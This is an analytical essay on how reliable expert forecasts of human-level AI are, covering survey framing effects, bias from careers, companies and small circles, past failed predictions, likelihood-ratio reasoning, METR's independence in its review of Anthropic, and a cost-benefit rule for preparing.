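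Grace's median answers from the 2016 survey show both effects together:

| What respondents had to supply | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 200 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance within 40 years | 30% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 3% |

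Researchers who were asked to name a year thought the chance of automating all tasks would reach 50% after 40 years, but those who were asked for the probability at 40 years put it at 30%. For automating all occupations, Grace gives 90 years for a 50% chance and Adamczewski gives 100. When asked about the next twenty years, researchers gave a 10% chance if the question mentioned tasks and 0.01% if it mentioned occupations. A government deciding what to do in those twenty years would find 10% alarming and could reasonably ignore 0.01%.

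When experts give very different forecasts depending on how a question is framed, at least one of those forecasts is wrong by a large amount, and many respondents probably had no settled forecast before they read the question. The framing effect does not show which forecast is too early or too late.

In 2023 the organisers also asked researchers how much of the distance to human ability their own area had covered since they began working in it, which did not require them to imagine human-level machines arriving. Someone who had worked for ten years and thought her area had covered a third of the distance would have twenty years to go at the same pace. The median result was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for tasks than to the 93 for occupations. This calculation ignores any acceleration, and an area such as image recognition can reach the human level long before machines can do everything.

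### Careers, companies and small circles

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, describe a common suspicion that researchers make forecasts that suit their careers. A researcher who says that human-level AI is about twenty years away gains credit for working on something that will soon matter, and nobody can prove her wrong before she retires. This incentive would pull forecasts towards twenty years, shortening the estimate of someone who privately expects fifty and lengthening that of someone who expects five.

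Leaders of AI companies have a more direct interest in predicting early dates, which help them attract investors and staff. In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. A month later Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be broadly better than almost all people at almost everything. Both men expected much faster progress than the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, but they had access to unreleased systems and plans that most panel members had not seen.

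Nobody has separated the effect of money from the effect of that knowledge. The panel's industry members, about a quarter of whom worked for five leading AI companies, did not forecast very differently from its academics, which hints that ordinary employees' forecasts may not differ much from those of outsiders. Commercial interest can also lead a company to play down its progress, for example to avoid regulation or to hide its plans from competitors. METR later found that Anthropic's public statement of August 2026 had understated the company's acceleration, though this does not show that the motive was commercial.

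Forecasters who read and talk to one another can also make the same mistake. Müller and Bostrom describe two small polls that preceded their own, one of 21 people at a 2009 conference on general intelligence and one of 35 people at a 2011 conference in Oxford. Many people were in both groups, so the second poll was only partly independent of the first.

A simple formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose that *n* forecasters are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have correlation *c*, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always make the same error. The average of their forecasts is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent forecasts:

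n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.3, 100 forecasters are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones. With 2,000 forecasters the number is still about 3.3, because adding people who share the same errors does almost nothing to cancel them. The 0.3 is hypothetical, since nobody has measured the correlation for AI forecasts. The direction of the shared error would depend on what the group believed to begin with.

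Researchers also seem to underestimate how much their colleagues disagree with them. In a 2016 survey, more than half of respondents guessed that they differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher on when human-level machines would arrive, although their forecasts varied enormously. In 2023, 44% guessed the same. One explanation is that people mostly discuss the question with those who already agree with them.

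### Predicting other people's answers

Organisers can also make errors when they report forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios for progress by 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid) as the best match for reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the institute first published that figure as the scenario's probability.

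Critics identified two problems. First, the report had left out the words "best matching". A world that fell well short of the rapid scenario might still resemble it more than the other two, so an expert could expect that scenario to be the best match without expecting everything in it to happen. Second, a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that he will win the election. Similarly, the experts' answers do not show how likely they thought rapid progress was, and that probability could be higher or lower than 23%.

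The institute accepted both points but did not accept every criticism of the question itself. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that even the slowest scenario was extremely aggressive, so someone who expected very little progress had no suitable choice. The institute replied that it had not designed the question to measure extreme outcomes, and that its panel understood "best matching" to include worlds slower than the slow scenario and faster than the rapid one.

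### What Armstrong and Sotala found

Checking past predictions is a more direct test of expert forecasts than listing possible biases. Armstrong and Sotala used 257 predictions about AI, made from 1950 onwards, that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from the literature. Only 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. AI Impacts later used an edited version of the collection to estimate selection bias.

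Armstrong converted each prediction into a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, the stated year if a forecaster gave it a 50% chance, and the median for a group of experts. Some people had predicted only superintelligence, or a machine slightly below the human level, and he left those dates unchanged. These rules made the predictions comparable but discarded everything the forecasters had said about their uncertainty.

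Predictions of when AI would arrive often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala could not distinguish current experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from those that had failed, and concluded that the experts' predictions probably contained the same errors.

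Armstrong and Sotala also tested the claim that people predict AI will arrive in time to save them from death. In 2007, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine proposed that forecasters tend to choose a date near the end of their own lives, which he called the Maes-Garreau law. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. About 17% would have done so if the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it. This counts against Kelly's version of the claim, but it doesn't rule out that people prefer dates they will live to see.

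The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to rest on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" instead of, for example, a model or a philosophical argument. An expert who explained her reasoning could therefore count as a non-expert. Five people, including Good and Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's actual field:

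| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Futurists and researchers on general intelligence most strongly favor dates that are neither very near nor very far off. They also have the most to gain if people think the subject will soon matter. This pattern fits the suspicion that career interest biases their forecasts, but it fits equally well if people who already expected such dates were more likely to enter these fields. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and the percentages for the "others" are consistent with a group of only eight predictions.

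Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title as Grace's, acknowledged the error but still concluded that experts are poor at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. His reasons were that experts still disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed, and psychologists had found that expertise develops only under certain conditions. The most important condition is prompt feedback. A weather forecaster learns tomorrow whether today's forecast was right and can adjust the next one. Someone who predicts human-level AI gets no such feedback and has only one arrival to predict.

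Armstrong and Sotala add that people are fairly good at estimating how long known work will take, but very bad at predicting when someone will have a new idea. Mathematicians, for example, rarely predict when someone will solve a famous problem. If human-level machines need only more computers and engineering, extrapolating a trend may give a reasonable date. If they need a breakthrough, as about half the researchers in the Cybernews poll believed, the range of possible dates should be much wider.

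Estimates in the AI Impacts surveys have since fallen into the range that Armstrong and Sotala found suspicious. Researchers had given much longer estimates and shortened them as AI improved, which a habit of always saying "twenty years" would not explain.

### Good, Simon, Vinge and Kurzweil

Some of the best-known predictions have passed their deadlines. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

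| Forecaster | Made in | Prediction | Years ahead | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do by 1985 | 20 | Failed |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, by 2000 | 35 | Did not happen |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | 12–37 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | A computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | 24 | Open |
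| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity by 2045 | 40 | Open |

Simon was plainly wrong. Good said only that the machine was "more likely than not" to appear by 2000, so its absence does not prove that he misjudged the probability, though it is some evidence that he did. Good also offered very little support for his dates. Armstrong and Sotala cite a paper he wrote in 1962, along with a prediction by Armstrong himself, as examples of predictions based simply on the forecaster's feelings.

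Vinge's forecast shows how much the scoring method can matter. Armstrong's rule would reduce Vinge's range to the single year 2017, and the forecast would now count as a failure. But the range runs to 2030, and nothing has contradicted it yet.

Kurzweil claims that 86% of his predictions since the 1990s have been accurate, according to Emerj. Armstrong and Sotala recommend using such records to judge forecasters. But Kurzweil assessed his own predictions, and those that have come due concern earlier and mostly smaller steps than a singularity.

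Well-known failed forecasts are a poor sample of expert opinion because people remember them for their boldness. In Michie's poll of the early 1970s, 18% of respondents wrongly expected human-level computing within ten or twenty years. Another 25% chose more than fifty years, which was a much better answer, but people rarely quote it.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In the 2020s, forecasters often underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI reviewed a survey by the AI Digest in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in the field, usually five years or less, and the AI Digest had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. They expected AI to advance very quickly, and half thought machines would outdo people at every task by 2030. If the way forecasters are selected makes their forecasts too early, it should have had that effect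 on this group.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: computer security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
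| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right. One of these was for FrontierMath, where the accuracy is less impressive because some forecasters knew that OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey. The forecasts were too low for Cybench and OSWorld and too high for SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI suggests that the 20-point error on Cybench arose because some forecasters had not extended the existing trend and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous.

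Epoch AI found the revenue result most striking, as revenue was nearly twice the forecast. Part of the gap arose because the survey used an old starting figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The companies' combined revenue at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point, but it grew 4.8-fold. The same forecasters overestimated public concern more than threefold, a proportionally larger error, so they did not underestimate everything.

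They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. An event with a 30% chance happens three times in ten, so this result alone is weak evidence about their judgement. However, many had argued that AI could not give useful help to people with little training, and Epoch AI thinks they were wrong. Epoch AI also mentions another study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated this kind of help.

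The AI Futures Project's model made a similar error about the pace of research by giving less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues inferred in November 2026. The evidence for this error is weaker than a benchmark score because the acceleration is an estimate based on METR's judgement. If METR overestimated it, the model was less wrong than it appears. The group had earlier erred in the other direction, since in August it thought events were moving more slowly than in *AI 2027*.

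### Whether the errors share a direction

Failed predictions of human-level AI do not by themselves show that forecasters are too optimistic. Until people agree that human-level AI exists, only predictions that were too early can be shown to be wrong. If it arrives in 2030, a forecast of 2100 will have been seventy years too late, but today that forecast still counts as open. A list of failed predictions would therefore contain only early dates even if forecasters were just as likely to be too late.

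Researchers have revised their forecasts in both directions. In the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, they gave later dates for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks from the 2016 survey, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller. But between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier. In 2016, researchers had apparently expected too much of AI over the following few years, and in 2022 too little. These revisions show only that people changed their minds, but they make a constant bias towards early dates hard to believe.

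The errors therefore run in different directions. Selection and the silence of sceptics probably make long-range dates too early, perhaps by a few years or a couple of decades. Recent forecasts of measurable progress have more often been too low than too high. A survey's wording can shift its results by more than either of these errors.

Accuracy in forecasting 2025 benchmarks is also a poor guide to who is right about 2040. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task only after 2030 predicted the 2025 results slightly better than people who expected this sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Forecasters can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median forecast for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who expected it to take several decades.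 An important part of their disagreement was whether high benchmark scores bring a machine much closer to doing everything people do.

Small errors in an assumed growth rate also become larger errors the further ahead a forecast goes. Suppose one forecaster expects some ability to double every year and another expects it to double every nine months. After a year they predict a 2-fold and a 2.5-fold increase, a difference that one unusual result could hide. After ten years they predict a 1,000-fold and a 10,000-fold increase.

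Checking such long-range forecasts takes most of a career. Philip Tetlock, who studies expert judgement, began collecting long-range predictions about world politics in 1988 and added more in 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues analysed them in 2022 and 2023 in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

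## What a biased forecast can still tell us

In Tetlock's study, specialists beat generalists at forecasting, up to 25 years ahead, which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting which national borders would change. Long-range expert judgement can therefore be useful on one question and of little use on another, and nobody can yet check its accuracy on human-level machines. Anyone who has to act before that is possible must decide how much weight to give forecasts they know are faulty, which depends on the kind of fault.

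### Three ways a forecast can be wrong

If a bathroom scale always shows two kilograms too much, an owner who knows this can subtract two kilograms to get her correct weight. Forecasts have a *constant shift* if they are all too early, or all too late, by the same number of years. Anyone who knows that number can correct the forecasts by moving the dates.

A scale has *noise* if its readings of the same object vary by several kilograms. Subtraction doesn't help, because any reading could be too high or too low, so the owner should consider a wider range of weights possible. Forecasts are noisy when they depend on accidents such as which version of a question someone received.

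Expert forecasts carry no information if the experts would say "within decades" whether or not the singularity was coming. A scale stuck at 70 is uninformative in the same way, even when the person on it happens to weigh 70 kilograms. Someone who wants to ignore the experts completely has to show that their forecasts are stuck like this, and evidence that they are optimistic is not enough.

Random error in forecasts can make an early arrival more probable than the forecaster thought. Suppose her probabilities form a bell curve centred on 2060, with a standard deviation of 12 years. She then gives a 2.3% chance of arrival by 2036, two standard deviations before the centre. If forecasts like hers also contain a random error with a standard deviation of 16 years, the combined standard deviation is 20 years (the square root of 12² + 16²). The chance by 2036 rises to 11.5%, which makes arrival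 in the next ten years five times as likely. The chance of arrival after 2084 rises by the same amount. Widening the forecast in this way is consistent with the advice of Armstrong and Sotala, who concluded from their review of past predictions that people should be dramatically less certain about any AI date.

### How far an expert's answer should move an estimate

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that, before hearing from any expert, someone gives a 10% chance to the claim that human-level machines will arrive within 30 years. The experts then say "within decades". The table shows how likely she should then consider the claim, for three invented groups of experts.

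| Experts say it when the claim is true | Experts say it when the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | New chance if they say it | New chance if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% | 10% |

For the first row, imagine 1,000 possible worlds. The machines arrive within decades in 100 of them, and experts predict this in 90 of those. In the other 900, experts wrongly predict it in 270. They say "within decades" in 360 worlds and are right in 90, or 25%. A quicker method is to multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by a ratio of 3 gives 3 to 9, which is also 25%.

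Even in the first row, three out of four such announcements are false alarms. Experts can therefore have a long list of failed predictions even if their opinion more than doubles the chance of the predicted event. Critics of the forecasts would also need to know how often experts stay quiet when nothing is coming, but they often cite the failures as if those settled the matter.

The last column checks the opposite case. If an expert's "yes" raises the estimate, her "no" must lower it. Someone who would prepare just as hard after hearing "not for a century" as after hearing "within decades" isn't using the experts as evidence.

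Nobody has measured how often AI experts raise false alarms. Armstrong and Sotala's finding that current predictions resemble failed ones is the best support for the bottom row. The AI Impacts surveys are evidence against that row because the forecasts changed. In 2016 the surveyed researchers put the 50% year 45 years away, and in 2023 they put it 24 years away, so their answer to a question about the next 30 years changed from "probably not" to "probably".

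The researchers probably changed their answer because of progress that everyone could see, such as ChatGPT, which appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A person who raised her own estimate after using ChatGPT, and raises it again because researchers raised theirs, counts the same evidence twice. She needs the ratio for what the experts know and she doesn't, which is smaller than the ratio for everything they know.

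The ratio also differs between experts. Armstrong and Sotala expect experts to do better if they divide the problem into parts, make interim predictions that others can check, or write down their criteria as a model. But Armstrong and Sotala think outsiders usually cannot tell which group is right when many experts hold one view and many hold another. An outsider can still give each view some probability.

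### Adding 25 years to the 2023 survey

The researchers who answered the 2023 survey gave human-level machines a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. AI Impacts judged that predictions from the field were too early by "roughly decades", partly because about 80% of the surveys it had recorded were aimed at researchers in AI or general intelligence. If the bias is 25 years and affects every date equally, the corrected forecast is a 10% chance by 2052 and a 50% chance by 2072. Linear interpolation between those points gives an 18% chance by 2056.

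Optimists might go wrong in another way, by underestimating how long each step will take. The correction would then be to multiply the waits.

| Correction to the 2023 forecast | 10% by | 50% by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2027 | 2047 |
| Add 25 years to every date | 2052 | 2072 |
| Double every wait | 2031 | 2071 |

The two corrections give almost the same median arrival year, but their 10% dates are 21 years apart. AI Impacts compared the medians of different groups, so its comparison can't show which correction is right. Even before correction, the 10% date was less reliable than the median because it came largely from a minority of respondents. People deciding what to do in the 2030s would want to know which correction applies, but they can't find out from the surveys.

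Either correction may also go too far. AI Impacts points out that if the gap between optimistic and pessimistic groups is not a bias, one group probably has information that the other lacks. Adding 25 years would then discard that information.

A sceptic may reject even the corrected forecast and give, say, a 1% chance of arrival by 2052 and 10% by 2072. Someone who trusts both forecasts equally can average them, which gives 5.5% by 2052 and 30% by 2072. Giving the sceptic 80% of the weight lowers these figures to 2.8% and 18%. A sceptic who is certain that the machines will never come would affect the median arrival year much more than the chance of arrival by 2052. At equal weight, that chance would fall from 10% to 5%, but there would no longer be a median year, because the average could never rise above 50%.

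Averaging probabilities favours the higher one, since the result can't fall below that number times its weight. Some forecasters instead take the geometric mean of the odds. If the sceptic gives 0.01% and the survey gives 10%, the ordinary average is about 5%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.33%. One very confident sceptic can therefore nearly overrule the survey under the second method. He would need good reasons for such confidence, and he has had no more feedback on long-range AI forecasts than the experts have.

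### A starting estimate that uses no experts

The 10% in the likelihood-ratio table was an assumption. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried in 2021 to estimate such a starting probability without consulting expert forecasts. He called the results semi-informative priors. A *prior* is the probability someone gives a claim before considering the evidence in question. Davidson asked what a person should expect if she knew only that AI research began in 1956, that it had not reached its goal, and roughly how often ambitious research of this kind succeeds.

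In the simplest version, every year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and each failure lowers the estimate of that chance. If the chance for the first year was 1 in *f*, the probability of success in the next *m* years, after *n* years of failure, is:

m / (f − 1 + n + m)

Davidson favoured an *f* of about 300. With 70 years of failure by the end of 2026 and 30 years to come, the formula gives 30/399, or 7.5%. An *f* of 1,000 gives 2.7%, and an *f* of 100 gives 15%. The assumed 10% lies inside this range. Expert forecasts with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the 7.5% to about 20%, the 2.7% to about 8%, and the 15% to about 35%.

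Davidson also counted trials by research effort and by computing power, both of which have grown quickly, so recent years contain many more trials than early ones. His overall central estimate in 2021 was 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and about 20% by 2100. AI researchers' bias cannot affect these figures directly, but Davidson's own judgement can, because he chose *f* by comparing AI with other research goals, and people may reasonably disagree about which goals are comparable.

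The yearly version gives the same answer whether today's machines can barely write a sentence or can do much of the work in an AI laboratory. It is therefore a reasonable starting point, but it should then be adjusted for what machines can do. Even so, it shows that ignoring every AI expert does not by itself justify a probability near zero.

### Whether bad experts are evidence of a late arrival

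Supporters of preparing now make this last point more generally. If experts cannot predict when the machines will arrive, they say, their failure is no reason to think that the machines are far away, because errors run in both directions. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The two of them flew in 1903. (Like the famous predictions that came too early, this one is a poor sample.)

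The argument works against a critic who goes straight from "the experts are unreliable" to "it won't happen soon". If he discards their forecasts, he is only back at the estimate he had before seeing them. The argument is weaker if the experts' errors have a known direction. AI Impacts lists wishful thinking, underestimating how long projects take, and self-serving bias as other possible reasons for early dates, and it found few obvious reasons to expect the opposite error. If the forecasts are biased toward early dates, correcting them moves the predicted date later, as the critic wanted.

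Shifting the survey's forecasts to correct for possible bias still leaves an 18% chance by 2056, which is more than Davidson's method gives without any expert forecasts. The size of the shift is uncertain, because forecasters in the 2020s underestimated AI progress over the next year or two more often than they overestimated it.

The two-way argument is weakest for the shortest forecasts, so the unreliability of experts helps people who cite 2027 much less than people who cite 2050. If a forecast of 2050 is wrong, the true date may well be earlier. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 can be too late by a year at most, but too early by decades. Widening the range around it therefore moves nearly all the displaced probability to later years.

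The number of experts who agree can also mislead. Suppose ten experts each say "within decades", and each opinion alone has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If they formed their views independently, the ratios multiply to about 58, which raises a 10% chance to 87%. If nine of them are repeating what the tenth told them, the ratio stays at 1.5 and the chance rises only to 14%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the ten count as about 2.7 independent experts, and the chance rises to roughly 25%.

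In November 2026, Mother Jones collected warnings from Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself. Kokotajlo expected the intelligence explosion in 2027. Christiano saw a reasonable chance that, within six months, a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The magazine described their field as a small world, noting that Christiano and Cotra are married, and called METR's report on Anthropic the most influential new evidence. Because the three know one another and have read the same report, their warnings are much weaker evidence than three independent warnings would be. They are still stronger evidence than a single warning, since each of the three could have spotted a mistake in the report.

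### Companies with something to sell

Someone who stands to gain from a claim has a reason to make it whether or not it is true, which raises the rate of false alarms. Anthropic invited METR to examine its research while preparing to sell shares to the public, in what ETV Bharat reports could be the largest such sale ever. A claim that the company's products are improving twice as fast would appeal to investors. Suppose that such a company would announce rapid progress 95% of the time when it was real and 80% of the time when it was not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so a person who thought rapid progress had a 10% chance of being real should raise that to about 12% after the announcement.

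The invented 80% is probably too high. If AI companies chose what to report only for financial reasons, OpenAI, which also needs investors, would have claimed a doubling too. It reported only a small increase on a similar measure. In August, Anthropic had publicly understated how fast its research was accelerating.

Companies also have reasons to understate their progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A company that admits to crossing such a threshold invites questions about what it will do next. Companies may overstate their progress to impress investors and understate it to reassure regulators, so adjusting their statements by a fixed number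 of years or percentage points won't correct the bias.

Armstrong and Sotala suggest a test for arguments made by people with no claim to expertise. The reader imagines the same argument coming from somebody else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, and asks whether it would be just as convincing. The test also works well for experts with a stake in the outcome, as long as they publish their data and reasoning. OpenAI's figures pass it fairly well. METR's report on Anthropic does not, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that mattered, and what remains is largely METR's word. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. How convincing the report is therefore depends heavily on who METR is, since readers are relying on its judgement as well as its honesty.

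### How independent METR is

METR is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of the leading ones, but it uses significant amounts of free computing that the companies provide. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists what the company looks for in an evaluator, including holding no equity in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial criterion, but it is less clear whether it meets the operational one, because it could not do this kind of work without access that only the companies can grant.

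In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledged that its work depends on strong relationships with companies and that this had influenced the project. It pushed back on relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR still stood by its conclusions.

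The most worrying concession allowed any company to withdraw, without the public knowing, before approving the use of its private information. A company could have done so because it disliked the direction of the assessment. Under such terms, the published findings will tend to come from companies with less to hide, so the absence of a damning report is only weak evidence that there was nothing to find.

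The terms have since improved. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes an arrangement from October 2026 under which six METR employees have office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic. The company cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators, and had earlier sought significant control over what outsiders could publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that researchers and evaluators were concerned about this influence. The report on the doubled pace came from separate, earlier work, so the new terms do not make it more credible.

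Critics also point to personal ties. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered one of the report's co-authors a job during the project. The co-author declined, and METR disclosed the offer. METR's updated policy would now require someone in that position to withdraw from the work. METR said that none of its employees held equity in Anthropic at the time, but it had acknowledged in May that some have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". A staff member told the magazine that METR considers it extremely important to minimise such pressures. Mother Jones notes that the arrangement still falls far short of the standards for bank examiners, to whom Anthropic has compared its evaluators.

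Bass (2026) goes much further in a post on X. He accuses Anthropic of seeking *regulatory capture*, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, and says METR's wider circle of funders depends on Anthropic's success. His financial claims are unverified and are poor grounds for dismissing METR's measurements, but they show how some people interpret any warning from this circle.

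It is hard to say which way these pressures would push METR's estimate. Because METR depends on access, it should be reluctant to embarrass Anthropic. But a doubled pace is embarrassing to Anthropic because the company had publicly claimed less, and also flattering because it is about to sell shares. Friendships among people who worry about AI might push the estimate up. Since the direction of any bias is unclear, it is sensible to treat it as noise and widen the range around METR's figure.

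METR's record suggests that its conclusions depend on the evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model was very low, because other evidence, including its own tests, pointed that way. METR would probably not have criticized the report if it simply repeated Anthropic's views, or endorsed the conclusion if it were determined to raise the alarm.

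According to thezvi, METR's staff also had not expected the substantial acceleration they found at Anthropic, and one member, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. People tend to find what they look for, so a result that contradicts the investigators' expectations is more persuasive than one that confirms them. thezvi is more critical and takes the surprise as a sign that the team's earlier estimates were mistaken, which can also be true.

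### Insiders who ask for a slowdown

In July 2026 more than 1,100 researchers at leading AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. A slowdown could reduce the value of their shares and the importance of their work, so they appear to be speaking against their own interest, and most of us believe people more readily when they do that.

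On this reading, their request is strong evidence. The starting chance is again 10%, this time for the claim that AI is about to advance faster than people can control it. If 20% of insiders would speak up when the claim was true, and only 2% when it was false, then learning that one randomly chosen insider has spoken up has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the chance to 53%. thezvi adds that insiders had been saying publicly for some time that their private information was alarming. When METR saw some of that information, it reached a similar view. If the insiders had been exaggerating, an outsider with access should have found less than they claimed, though METR's evidence included interviews with Anthropic's own staff.

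Alternatively, a slowdown may not be against the insiders' interest. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Strict rules may burden the leading companies less than their smaller rivals, which is why critics accuse them of regulatory capture. Some researchers probably joined these companies because they already feared advanced AI, and would have asked for a slowdown whatever they saw there. And anyone who calls for everyone to slow down together gives up nothing until the others agree. If 15% of insiders would speak up even when the claim was false, the ratio falls to 1.33 and the chance rises only to 13%.

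The reactions to Amodei's proposal fit both readings. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed. Anthropic's rivals should have objected if it had wanted to hold them back, but all four companies are near the front of AI development and might gain from keeping others out. Huang sells chips to the whole industry, so his opposition also matches his interest and is weak evidence about whether the danger is real.

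Ordinary researchers' warnings are more credible than executives', because ordinary researchers don't set company strategy and would gain from regulatory capture mainly through their shares. The number who sign is weaker evidence than it looks, because colleagues persuade one another to sign and the count leaves out those who read the request and declined. Sacrifices that people have already made distinguish sincere warnings from self-interested ones better than signatures do. A researcher who resigns before her shares vest, or a company that holds back a finished product, gives something up whether or not anyone else follows.

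## From a forecast to a reason to prepare

Suppose someone has allowed for the experts' biases and settled on a 10% chance that human-level machines will arrive within 30 years. That number alone gives her no reason to prepare. She also needs reason to think that the machines could do harm and that preparing could prevent or reduce it.

### The decision rule

A simple rule combines the forecast with the other things she needs to know. She should prepare if:

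probability × loss × share of the loss that preparation would prevent > cost

The probability that matters here is the chance of harm, which is smaller than the chance of arrival because the machines might do more good than damage. Müller and Bostrom also asked their respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and to judge its long-run effect on humanity. On average, the respondents gave a 52% chance that the effect would be good and a 31% chance that it would be bad, including an 18% chance of an "existential catastrophe". The most cited authors put the chance of a bad effect at 21%.

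Suppose a government is considering a $1 billion research programme. It accepts a 10% chance that the singularity arrives within 30 years and a 20% chance that the result is bad if it does, which makes the chance of harm 2%. It assumes that the harm would cost $10 trillion, less than a tenth of the world economy's annual output, and that the programme would prevent 1% of this. The expected saving is then 2% × $10 trillion × 1%, or $2 billion, so the programme is worth its cost.

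These numbers are modest, because the loss is far smaller than human extinction and the programme prevents only 1% of it. The table shows the effect of changing one term at a time.

| Term | Original value | Changed to | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival within 30 years | 10% | 7.5% | $1.5 billion |
| Chance of arrival within 30 years | 10% | 50% | $10 billion |
| Chance that the result is bad | 20% | 5% | $0.5 billion |
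| Loss | $10 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.2 billion |
| Loss | $10 trillion | $100 trillion | $20 billion |
| Share prevented | 1% | 0.01% | $0.02 billion |
| Share prevented | 1% | 10% | $20 billion |

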